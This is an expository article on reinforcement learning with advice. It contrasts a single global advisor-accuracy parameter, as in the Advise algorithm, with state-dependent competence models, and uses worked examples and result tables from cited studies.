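# State-dependent models of advisor competence in reinforcement learning

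## Advice in reinforcement learning and the problem of uneven competence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and finding out which ones lead to reward, without being given the right answer for each situation. In large tasks this can take too long to be practical, so many researchers give the agent an advisor, which can be a person, another program or a language model. The advisor recommends actions or comments on those the agent has just taken.

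Advisors make mistakes, so the agent must decide how much to trust them. The simplest method is to assign the advisor one accuracy for the whole task, say 80%, and weigh all of its advice accordingly. State-dependent models of advisor competence let this accuracy vary with the situation. For example, a driving instructor may know every junction in his own town but very little about mountain roads. A pupil who knows only the instructor's average accuracy will trust him too much in the mountains and slightly too little in town.

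### How an agent learns without help

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, as far as the agent can observe it. For a warehouse robot, that might be its position, its load and whether something blocks the way. In each state the agent takes one of its available actions, such as driving forward or turning left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The designer writes the rule that produces these numbers. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes this rule as defining the agent's goals. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every state.

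The standard theory assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. The best action in a given state therefore does not depend on how the agent got there.

Rewards often come late. A robot that takes a wrong turn may lose nothing at first but arrive a minute late, so the agent uses Q-values to judge an action by everything that follows from it. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In every state, the optimal policy takes an action with the highest true Q-value.

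At the start the agent does not have the true Q-values. Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, builds up estimates of them in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it corrects one entry. If the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, the correction, as Najar and Chetouani (2020) give it in their survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, is

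Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′. The bracket compares what the step turned out to be worth (the reward, plus the discounted value of the best next action) with the old entry. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference goes into the table.

Suppose a corridor ends in an exit worth 10 points, all entries start at 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent's first trip through the exit raises the entry for the last step from 0 to 5. The entries for earlier steps stay at 0 because every entry ahead of them was still 0 when the agent passed. On the second trip, the entry for the second-to-last step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Each trip extends the reward's effect back by only one step, which is a large part of why learning is slow.

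The agent also has to try actions that look poor, since otherwise it would never find out that an estimate was too low. A common rule, ε-greedy choice, takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon). Researchers call the random tries exploration and the use of what has worked so far exploitation. Exploration takes longer as the table of Q-values grows, and even simple tasks can need large tables. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on a simple simulated car with eight on-off collision sensors, nine possible speeds and five actions, which gives a table of 11,520 entries. Advice helps because it can point the agent to good actions before it has made the many visits needed to find them.

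### Who advises, and in what form

The review *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) lists humans, other agents and stored collections of data as sources of advice. An agent may have several of these sources at once. Researchers call the source a trainer, teacher, demonstrator, oracle, suggester or mentor, more or less interchangeably, and "advisor" covers all of these terms.

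In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) distinguish two forms of advice. Evaluative advice judges the action the agent has just taken, in the simplest case as right or wrong. Informative advice recommends an action for the current state. An advisor who evaluates only has to recognise a good or bad result, whereas one who recommends has to know the right action beforehand. But a recommendation carries more information. With eight actions to choose from, naming one gives the agent three bits (log₂ 8), while a verdict of right or wrong gives it one.

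The literature does not always reliably distinguish evaluative from informative advice. The Advise algorithm, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013), uses evaluative advice because it takes "right" and "wrong" labels after each action, but Bignold and colleagues (2022) class it as informative. Some advice is both, such as a correction that shows the agent that its last action was wrong and which action would have been right.

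Najar and Chetouani also distinguish advice from demonstration. A demonstrator performs the task so that the agent can learn from the example, while an advisor, in their narrower sense, communicates with the agent without performing the task. They acknowledge that other authors have sometimes counted demonstrations as advice. The distinction matters little for questions of competence, since a demonstrator, like an advisor, can be expert in one part of a task and clumsy in another.

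Advice can come before training or during it. The review by Bignold and colleagues describes a robot soccer experiment in which a person gave the defending players two rules in advance, to move closer to the ball when away from it and to kick it when near, and then took no further part. In Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated task in which an agent learns to bake a cake, a human watches throughout and gives extra rewards or punishments, for instance when the agent leaves out the eggs. A live advisor can react to what the agent is doing but has to watch it train. In an intermediate approach, the advisor reviews recordings of the agent's earlier runs and comments on particular moments. Each comment still applies to one state, even though the agent is no longer in it.

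Rules can apply in states that the advisor never looked at. The agents that Bignold and colleagues described in 2021 store rules such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right" and reuse them wherever the condition holds. A good rule saves the advisor from making many separate recommendations, but a bad rule, or a good one whose condition is too broad, repeats the same error across matching states.

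The damage an error does depends partly on where the advice enters the learning process. If the agent adds the advisor's verdicts to its rewards, persistent errors can change which policy earns the most, and the agent then learns the wrong behaviour even if its learning algorithm works correctly. If the agent always follows the advisor's recommendations, it never tries the alternatives and so cannot discover that the advisor was wrong. Storing advice makes errors worse, because the agent can repeat a mistake each time it returns to the same state instead of making it once. Bignold and colleagues therefore argue that the agent must be able to discard or ignore stored advice.

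### Accuracy and availability

An advisor can fail an agent by giving wrong advice or by giving none, so it helps to distinguish accuracy from availability. Accuracy is the share of advice that is correct. Advice is correct if it agrees with the optimal policy, either by recommending an optimal action or by labelling an optimal action "right" or a non-optimal one "wrong". Availability is how often the advisor gives advice. In Bignold and colleagues' human trial, availability in a state was the number of times the advisor gave advice there relative to the number of times the agent visited. Griffith and colleagues make the same distinction, using C for accuracy and L for the likelihood of getting any feedback.

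An agent that receives no advice carries on as an ordinary learner, so the main effect is that it learns more slowly than it would with good advice. Wrong advice can leave the agent worse off than if it had learned alone. More advice helps when the advisor is mostly correct, but an agent that trusts a mostly wrong advisor would do better with less advice.

An advisor's accuracy is hard to measure because checking whether advice is correct requires knowing the optimal policy, and Bignold and colleagues note that anyone who has that policy does not need a learning agent. Experimenters therefore use small problems with known solutions. A popular one is Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. A robot doing real work has no known solution to check advice against, so either its designers tell it how accurate the advisor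 is, or it has to estimate this from labels and rewards.

Bignold and colleagues name negligence, misunderstanding, latency (the advice arrives after the agent has moved on), malice, and noise in whatever interprets the advisor's words or gestures as causes of wrong advice. It seems unlikely that all of these affect every part of a task equally. A faulty button garbles labels equally in every state, but misunderstanding should be concentrated in the parts of the task that the advisor does not know. Bignold and colleagues warn that incorrect advice is a particular concern when the advisor is unfamiliar with the domain. Simulated advisors usually leave out this unevenness. Those in the 2021 experiments have the same fixed probability in every state of replacing the optimal action with a wrong one, which is convenient for a controlled experiment but assumes that competence is even. The human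 trial, which mapped accuracy state by state, provides some evidence on whether real advisors' errors cluster in particular states.

### A warehouse with five zones

Suppose a warehouse robot works in five zones, and a human advisor labels its actions right or wrong. His labels are correct 95% of the time in the four zones where he has worked for years, but 30% of the time in the fifth, where he has never worked. If he gives the same number of labels in each zone, his average accuracy is (4 × 95 + 30) / 5 = 82%.

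An advisor who guessed at random would label about half the actions correctly, so ignorance alone does not explain an accuracy of 30% in the fifth zone. He is probably applying rules that no longer hold. For example, robots might have to enter every aisle from the north end in the four old zones, but from the south in the fifth because of where the loading doors are. If the advisor does not know this, he labels the action wrong when a robot correctly enters from the south, and right when it enters from the north, into oncoming traffic. He is still right 30% of the time because some of what he knows holds in every zone, such as that a robot should stop for a person in its path.

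The comparison with a coin works only because there are two possible labels. An advisor choosing at random among eight actions would be right one time in eight, so 30% accuracy would be well above chance.

The advisor labels as freely in the fifth zone as anywhere else. If he had known the limits of his knowledge, he might have stayed silent there, and the robot would have faced the milder problem of low availability. The fifth zone is also new to the advisor regardless of how familiar it is to the robot. On the robot's first day, all five zones are new to it, but only the fifth is new to him. After a month of driving, the robot may have learned more about the fifth zone than he has, while his labels there are still as bad as before.

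With a single accuracy estimate of 82%, the robot would trust the advisor too much in the fifth zone, where he is right only 30% of the time, and slightly too little in the other four, where he is right 95% of the time. With a separate estimate for each zone, it could rely on his labels where he is good and discount or even reverse them where he is bad. But the robot has to estimate these accuracies from labels and rewards, and dividing that data among five zones leaves less for each estimate. The zones are also given in this example, whereas in a real warehouse the limits of the advisor's knowledge would not be marked. The choice between one estimate and several depends on how much the robot would gain from the extra estimates and how much evidence it would need to make them useful.

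## One accuracy number for the whole task

The Advise algorithm (Griffith and colleagues, 2013) assumes the advisor is equally accurate in every state and uses a single number for that accuracy. Most earlier methods converted "right" into a bonus and "wrong" into a penalty, so the designer had to choose the size of the bonus. Advise instead treats each label as evidence about which action is optimal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the central theoretical contribution of this line of work as the recognition that human feedback is not a reward.

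### From labels to a policy

The designer gives Advise one number, the accuracy C, which Griffith and colleagues call the consistency of the feedback. C is a global parameter, with the same value for every state and action. The likelihood of feedback, L, does not appear in the formulas. An action without a label keeps the probability it had before.

For each pair of state s and action a, the agent tracks Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. A "right" and a "wrong" label of equal accuracy cancel out, so five "right" and two "wrong" labels give Δ = 3, the same as three "right" labels alone.

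Before any labels arrive, the agent gives the action a 50% chance of being optimal. If the action is optimal, the advisor calls it "right" with probability C. If it is not, he calls it "right" by mistake with probability 1 − C. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

P(a is optimal in s) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label raises the probability from 50% to 80%, a second to 94% and a third to 98%. One "wrong" label lowers it to 20%. If C = 0.5, the labels have no effect. If C is below 0.5, the agent counts a "right" label against the action.

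This formula judges each action separately, so several actions can be optimal in the same state. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assume that the advisor has only one optimal action in mind. The weight of action a then also depends on the labels of the other actions j in that state:

C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over the other actions)

The agent divides each weight by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives the same result as weighting each action by (C / (1 − C))^Δ, which is the form *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) uses. For example, with four actions, C = 0.8 and a single "right" label, the labelled action has a weight of 4 and the others each have a weight of 1, so the agent gives the labelled action a probability of 57% and the others 14% each. As Griffith and colleagues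 explained to their reviewers, a yes to one action counts as a no to the rest, so the agent learns more from each label. If the advisor approves of two actions, both still become more likely relative to the bad ones, but more slowly.

The labels give the agent a feedback policy, π_F. It also has a policy of its own, π_R, learned from rewards. Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. By drawing many samples from these distributions and counting how often each action comes out on top, the agent estimates the probability that each action is best. It then multiplies the two policies:

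π ∝ π_R × π_F

If the agent's own experience gives left 60% and right 40%, and the labels give left 20% and right 80%, the products are 0.12 for left and 0.32 for right, so the agent goes right 73% of the time. Multiplying is correct if the two sources' errors are independent. When probabilities are multiplied, a source with a flat distribution has no influence, so when C is close to 0.5 the agent acts almost entirely on its own experience.

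### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games. Their Pac-Man board was a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The agent earned 500 points for eating both pellets and lost 500 if the ghost caught it. In Frogger, a frog had to cross a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards, and the rewards and penalties were similar.

The advisor was a program that labelled the agent's moves based on the optimal actions, which a person had marked beforehand for every state. C and L were the same in every state. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into points. Reward Shaping adds the points to the reward, Action Biasing adds them to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action, and Control Sharing sometimes lets the action with the best labels override the agent's own choice.

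Each score below is the advised learner's total reward over 300 episodes minus an unaided learner's, as a share of the maximum possible reward. Zero means no gain from advice. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score first, then the Frogger score.

| Method | L = 1, C = 1 | L = 1, C = 0.55 | L = 0.1, C = 1 | L = 0.5, C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
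| Control Sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward Shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

The original table appears to have the settings of the two middle conditions swapped. The arrangement here follows the headings, which fit the paper's discussion.

Advise gained the most from perfect advice and lost almost nothing when advice was barely better than chance. The other methods had been tuned for perfect advice, so they gave poor advice too much weight. But Action Biasing and Reward Shaping both beat Advise in Pac-Man with moderate advice. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, Advise still helped at C = 0.8, while the other three made almost no difference because their settings depended on the size of the task.

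Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong estimates of C. The true value was 0.8, and the agent used 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. With the low estimate, the agent wasted most of the advice. The high estimate sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when labels are rare. They recommend the closest possible overestimate. This is reasonable if the advisor is 80% accurate in every state, as this one was, but riskier if the 80% is an average that includes states where the advisor is usually wrong.

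People did well as advisors too. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 volunteers label recorded Pac-Man games and set C to 0.7 for all of them. On one board, agents averaged 426 points without advice, 444 with a simulated advisor and 462 with the volunteers' labels. On another, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. So one rough value of C can work for everybody. But the volunteers had practised the game before labelling, and a small Pac-Man board has few situations where a practised player wouldn't know what to do.

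### Noise and ignorance

Griffith and colleagues assume that the person giving feedback knows the right answer, and that errors enter in the channel between what the person means to communicate and what the agent observes. A faulty button can cause such an error, and so might a classifier that decodes the advisor's brain activity. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses a classifier to detect the brain's response to an error, and the result helps to train a robot arm. The person may see that the arm has gone wrong while the classifier misses it.

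A single accuracy number describes this kind of error well, provided that the channel is equally noisy everywhere. If the button garbles one press in five, independently each time, the advisor can also press it repeatedly and the errors will average out.

Human feedback can also be noisy. The 50 evaluators in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) gave very different feedback on nearly identical stretches of behaviour from one moment to the next. Some apparent incompetence may therefore be the kind of inconsistency that a global C handles well.

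Ignorance is different because its effect depends on the state the advisor is judging. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, gives the example of a person who does not understand the joint limits of a robot arm. He may recommend an efficient path that the arm cannot follow, so his feedback is wrong near the limits and correct elsewhere. In the paper's robot experiment, a camera system judged whether the gripper was moving towards a cup. The gripper completely hid the cup in 25% of states, and in those states the system could label a good move as bad because it could not detect the cup.

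A simulated advisor can also have this problem. Cederborg and colleagues built theirs from one policy that always won at Pac-Man, and it labelled every departure from that policy "wrong". Its labels were correct when only one move would escape the ghost, but when several moves would have won, it labelled good moves wrong. This is probably why the volunteers did better.

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, found a similar weakness in trained agents that advised others on how to clean a table. There were two routes to a clean table, and an agent that specialised in the shorter one earned the most reward. But it had hardly visited some states on the other route, so it had no basis for recommending actions there. An agent with more even experience earned less reward but was the better advisor. When they then varied the advisor's accuracy, they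 still used one value for all states, as Griffith and colleagues had done.

A global C represents the gaps in these advisors' knowledge as if they were noise spread over the whole task. Some models make much the same simplification by using a single rationality coefficient to describe how reliably a person chooses well.

### Three labels in the fifth zone

Suppose the warehouse robot from the previous section knows its advisor's average accuracy of 82% exactly and uses it as C. In the fifth zone, where he is right only 30% of the time, it wrongly enters an aisle from the north, and he labels the move "right" three times. With C = 0.82 and Δ = 3, the robot's belief that the move is optimal is

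0.82³ / (0.82³ + 0.18³) = 0.551 / 0.557 ≈ 99%

With the accuracy that actually applies in that zone, it would be

0.30³ / (0.30³ + 0.70³) = 0.027 / 0.370 ≈ 7%

In a familiar zone, the same three labels give a probability of 99% with C = 0.82 and 99.99% with the true value of 0.95. The robot would act practically the same way with either value. Almost all the harm from using one number occurs in the fifth zone.

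More labels would not correct the robot's mistake in the fifth zone. Griffith and colleagues argue that, given enough time, feedback should contain enough information for the agent to choose the optimal policy with probability 1, as long as L is above zero and C is not exactly 0.5. This works if the advisor is equally accurate everywhere and the agent's estimate of C is on the correct side of 0.5. In the fifth zone, ten labels on a wrong action will include, on average, seven "right" and three "wrong", so Δ = 4 and the robot becomes 99.8% sure that the action is optimal. After twenty labels, with Δ = 8, it is more than 99.999% sure. If it had used 0.30 as its estimate of C, its belief would have fallen to about 3% after ten labels and 0.1% after twenty.

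| Average result for a wrong action in the fifth zone | Belief with C = 0.82 | Belief with c(s) = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labels, Δ = 4 | 99.8% | 3% |
| 20 labels, Δ = 8 | over 99.999% | 0.1% |

An advisor who merely guesses in the fifth zone can also make the robot almost certain of an arbitrary belief. His "right" and "wrong" labels would rarely balance exactly. After 100 guesses, one label typically outnumbers the other by about 8, which is enough to make the robot almost certain when C = 0.82. Where the advisor is right more than half the time, an estimate above 0.5 will eventually lead the robot to the correct belief, and a poor estimate mainly slows the robot down.

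The robot also learns from its own rewards, which could make up for bad advice. A reviewer of the Advise paper asked how the algorithm would handle people who are systematically inconsistent, such as animal trainers who first reward a rat for approaching a chain and later only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels guide exploration, and that once they taper off, the agent's own learned policy should produce the right behaviour. This is partly convincing, because Advise doesn't change the rewards or Q-values. But the formula has no term that makes old labels fade, so the robot keeps multiplying by them after the advisor has left.

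How much that matters depends on how certain the robot's own policy can become. Cederborg and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), and set the temperature τ to 1.5. If the correct action's Q-value is 10 points higher than its rival's, this rule favours the correct action by about 790 to 1. Suppose the correct action then receives five more "wrong" labels than "right" ones, while its rival has no labels. With C = 0.82, the labels favour the rival by about 980 to 1, so the robot chooses the rival slightly more often than the correct action. The difference in Q-values levels off as learning finishes, but Δ can keep growing for as long as the advisor keeps giving labels.

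The formula also treats each label as independent evidence. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is an approximation, because a person who has misjudged an action in some state once may be more likely to misjudge it again. The warehouse advisor believes that robots should enter from the north, so he will approve of it on Tuesday for the same reason as on Monday. If his second and third labels merely repeat the first, they should not change the robot's belief. It should stay at 82% with C = 0.82 instead of rising to 99%, and at 30% with the true accuracy instead of falling to 7%. Knowing how accurate the advisor is in each zone corrects the direction of the robot's inference, but the robot can still count the same opinion several times.

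Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested how Advise performs when labels are wrong in particular states. In a simulated task, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. They randomly picked a share of the states to receive correct labels and tried ten values of C between 0.01 and 0.99. They compared these with REPaIR, their method for using rewards to decide whether to keep, discard or reverse a label on a particular action in a particular state. When 40% of states had correct labels, adding REPaIR did significantly better than all ten values of C. However, the paper does not list 40% among the levels at which REPaIR beat an agent that learned without advice. At 80%, REPaIR beat the unaided agent and half of the values of C, but two of the ten values beat REPaIR. A single number can evidently work well when the advisor is right in most states and the designer chooses the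 right number.

### Where an estimate of C comes from

A designer rarely knows C in advance. Griffith and colleagues accepted that a fixed value might not be enough for real people and suggested estimating C during learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) gives a method for doing this with several advisors at once.

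Their agent first estimates an accuracy C(s, a) for the state and action it has just experienced. It compares the labels there with its current beliefs about which action is optimal, which it draws from both its own policy and the labels. It then moves the advisor's overall estimate part of the way towards the result:

C ← C + α [ C(s, a) − C ]

Here α is the learning rate for the estimate of C. It is larger when the evidence from the current state is strong compared with what the agent has already collected. Yamagata and colleagues measure this strength by the number of labels in the state and the size of its Q-values, which start near zero and usually grow as the agent learns.

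They tested the method in Pac-Man with eight simulated advisors, whose accuracies were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates settled on the true values, and the agent did better than one that assumed an accuracy of 0.8 for all of them. An advisor who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to reverse his labels. But each advisor again had one accuracy for the whole game, so the method had only one value to estimate per advisor.

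For an uneven advisor, the procedure estimates his average accuracy over the states where the agent has checked his labels. States count most if the agent visits them often, has many labels for them and already understands them. If the warehouse robot has only worked in the four old zones, its estimate will be close to 0.95, which is good for those zones. When the robot enters the fifth zone, which is new to both it and the advisor, it still uses 0.95, and three mistaken "right" labels make it 99.99% sure of a wrong action. It gives his labels even more weight than it would if it used his overall average of 82%.

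The estimate will fall as the robot spends time in the fifth zone, but this does not solve the problem. If a fraction f of the checks, all weighted equally, comes from that zone, the estimate is 0.95 − 0.65f, which stays above 0.5 until f reaches about 69%. Until then, the robot still counts the advisor's "right" as evidence for an action. Beyond that point, it reverses his labels everywhere, including in the four zones where he is almost always correct.

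Yamagata and colleagues propose, as future work, estimating accuracy separately for groups of states, which they say could detect an advisor who becomes unreliable only in certain situations. The robot would then need enough checks in each group. Erskine and colleagues extended Advise in 2025 by replacing the running average with a probability distribution over each advisor's accuracy and having the agent request labels where it was most uncertain. They still kept one accuracy per advisor for all states.

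## What makes a model state-dependent

A state-dependent model replaces the single number C with a function c(s), the probability that advice given in state s is correct. As before, advice is correct if it agrees with the optimal policy. A global C is the special case in which c(s) is the same in every state. Advise can use either, because its formula stays the same when c(s) replaces C.

The advisor's average accuracy depends on where the advice falls as well as on what he knows. If w(s) is the share of his advice that he gives in state s, then

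average accuracy = Σ w(s) × c(s)

The warehouse advisor averages 82% when his labels are spread evenly across the five zones. If the robot moves half its work to the fifth zone, his average drops to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 30 = 62.5%, even though his knowledge hasn't changed. A value of C measured on one set of jobs may therefore be wrong for the next.

### From a table to a function

The most detailed form of c(s) is a table with one entry per state. For the simulated car with eight collision sensors and nine speeds, the table would hold 2⁸ × 9 = 2,304 accuracies. A table can represent any pattern of competence, but a label in one state doesn't improve the estimate for any other state.

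Grouping states into regions leaves fewer values to learn. The warehouse needs only five, and every label in a zone improves the estimate for the whole zone. But each value is still an average, though over a smaller area. The advisor's 30% in the fifth zone combines his labels on entering aisles, which are mostly wrong, with his labels on stopping for people, which are right.

A function of state features can extend an estimate to states where the advisor has never given a label. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use such a function for people who demonstrate a task. Each state has a list of numbers, f(s), for the skills it calls for, and each demonstrator has a list, ω, for how good he is at them. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, f(s)·ω, which a sigmoid function turns into an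 expertise level between 0 and 1:

ρ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(s)·ω))

Suppose the warehouse robot used this formula for c(s), with two features: the share of a zone's aisles that robots enter from the north and the share they enter from the south. Weights of 2.94 for north and −0.85 for south reproduce the advisor's accuracies of 95% and 30%. If robots enter half of a sixth zone's aisles from each direction, its score is 1.05, and the formula predicts 74% accuracy before the advisor has labelled anything there. The prediction depends on features that capture the differences affecting his accuracy. If the robot described zones by their floor area, it could not tell the fifth zone from an old one of the same size.

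In Beliaev and colleagues' model for a fixed set of actions, the demonstrator follows the optimal policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. If one of k actions is optimal, the demonstrator's accuracy is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k rather than ρ, so it never falls below chance. The model can therefore represent someone who knows nothing about a state, but not someone whose beliefs about it are wrong.

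Recent work on advice often uses none of these forms. The simulated advisors in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) have one accuracy for the whole task, either 1.0 or 0.9.

### One rationality coefficient

Accuracy can vary between states even in a model with a single parameter. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, assume that an advisor recommends action a in state s with probability

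P(a) ∝ exp(λ Q(s, a))

where the rationality coefficient λ (lambda), which other papers often write as β, describes how reliably he picks good actions. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always recommending the best action. In their example, three actions have Q-values of 5, 4 and 3. With λ = 1, the advisor recommends the best one 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. If the values were 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, the same advisor would recommend the best action only 37% of the time.

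So this model produces a kind of c(s), but the differences in Q-values determine its shape. The advisor makes most of his mistakes where they reduce the expected return only slightly. This is plausible for a competent person in a hurry, who may not bother to work out which of two nearly equal routes is better but will notice a cliff. It may not hold for an ignorant advisor, who may not know the cliff is there.

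Other models with one parameter distribute the errors differently. In an earlier paper, *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022), Asmar and Kochenderfer also tried an advisor who recommends the best action with a fixed probability and otherwise picks among the rest with equal probability. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) makes every wrong recommendation the worst available action. The table compares the average loss from following each advisor for one step when all three are right 67% of the time in the middle column.

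| Advisor | Q-values 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 | Q-values 5, 4, 3 | Q-values 50, 40, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.0005 |
| 67% accurate, errors spread evenly | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 67% accurate, errors always the worst action | 0.07 | 0.67 | 6.7 |

The three models are hard to tell apart when little is at stake, but when the stakes are high, the λ model predicts almost no loss and the other two predict large losses.

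An agent that wrongly assumes the λ model can draw false conclusions from an advisor's serious mistake. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agents treat a recommendation as evidence about facts they cannot observe. In an example from their 2022 paper, a pilot at low altitude knows there is another aircraft to his left when a controller suggests turning left. The pilot considers what would make that turn sensible, such as high ground ahead, and updates his beliefs. This works well if the controller can see the ground, but if the controller is using an outdated map, the pilot infers a hill that does not exist. The worse the suggestion looks, the more strongly he infers it.

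Like the expertise formula, the λ model always gives the best action the highest probability, so it cannot represent accuracy below chance. It also treats errors as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate this with a person who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. The model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it cannot learn from the repetition. When they tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. Those people were acting rather than advising, but the warehouse advisor repeats his mistake about aisle entrances in the same way.

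One remedy is to let λ vary with the state, as Lerner (2024) does in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*. He concedes that states are not obviously the right unit, since a person may be bad at a particular manoeuvre or tired. But he argues that the state is often the best available sign of when a situation becomes unfamiliar, and that some states only come up during certain manoeuvres. The preprint offers almost no evidence beyond a preliminary test in which the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents.

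In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) gave each of four simulated teachers a λ that was highest in one part of the task and decreased with distance from it. The teachers compared pairs of short recordings, and an agent learned its rewards from their answers. When the task was to make a simulated figure walk, the agent's average reward was 259 if it chose teachers at random and 890 if it always asked the teacher with the highest λ for the question. In a pole-balancing task, the averages were 396 and 756. These gains show the benefit of knowing the teachers' expertise perfectly, because the experimenters gave the agent the true values of λ, which a real agent would have to estimate.

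Estimating λ is harder than estimating C in one respect. Doubling every Q-value and halving λ leaves the advisor's behaviour unchanged, so an agent cannot infer both λ and the scale of the Q-values from advice alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating the coefficient requires a known reward function for calibration. An agent that receives rewards from its environment can use them to set the scale, but only once its own Q-values are reasonably accurate.

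### Reliability that changes with time

An advisor can also get better or worse during a task, for instance because he tires or a sensor degrades. Asmar and Kochenderfer's 2025 agent allows for this by keeping a probability for each of five advisor types, with λ equal to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. In its model, the advisor stays the same type after each step with probability 1 − t and switches with probability t, with the other four types equally likely. In their experiments, t is either 0 or 0.05.

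The agent then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each recommendation. Suppose it starts with 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% on the five types, in order of increasing λ, and the advisor recommends the action worth 4 in the state where the actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. A random advisor would do this a third of the time, but one with λ = 5 would do it less than 1% of the time. The probabilities become about 26%, 37%, 36%, 1% and nearly zero, so one second-best recommendation almost rules out the two best types. If no more advice comes, the probabilities slowly move towards 20% each because of the switching assumption.

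The agents in these experiments know the rules of the task and plan with them, unlike a Q-learner, which learns from scratch. But they lack information about the current situation. In Tag, an agent chases an opponent it cannot see until both are in the same square. The agent loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for a successful tag and loses 10 for a failed one. In RockSample, a robot gains 10 points for each good rock it samples, loses 10 for each bad one and gains 10 for reaching the exit. It has a noisy sensor for telling good rocks from bad ones.

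The scores below are average rewards per trial with an advisor whose λ stayed constant. In cells with two numbers, the first is for a poor advisor (λ = 1) and the second is for a good one (λ = 5).

| Agent | Tag | RockSample, 8 rocks | RockSample, 4 rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −10.7 | 21.6 | 10.2 |
| Follows advice without judging it | −13.7 / −3.3 | 12.4 / 27.6 | 3.2 / 16.3 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −8.0 / −3.9 | 23.6 / 26.9 | 13.1 / 15.3 |
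| Assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 / −2.8 | 15.0 / 27.9 | 10.0 / 16.5 |
| Learns the type, t = 0 | −8.0 / −2.8 | 23.6 / 27.8 | 13.0 / 16.5 |
| Learns the type, t = 0.05 | −8.0 / −2.8 | 23.3 / 27.8 | 12.9 / 16.5 |

Learning the advisor's type worked nearly as well as knowing it, and allowing for switches that never happened lowered performance by at most 0.3 points. When Asmar and Kochenderfer changed the advisor's λ partway through a run of Tag, the agent with t = 0.05 soon recovered after the advice got worse. The agent with t = 0 took much longer because new evidence had to outweigh all the evidence from before the change.

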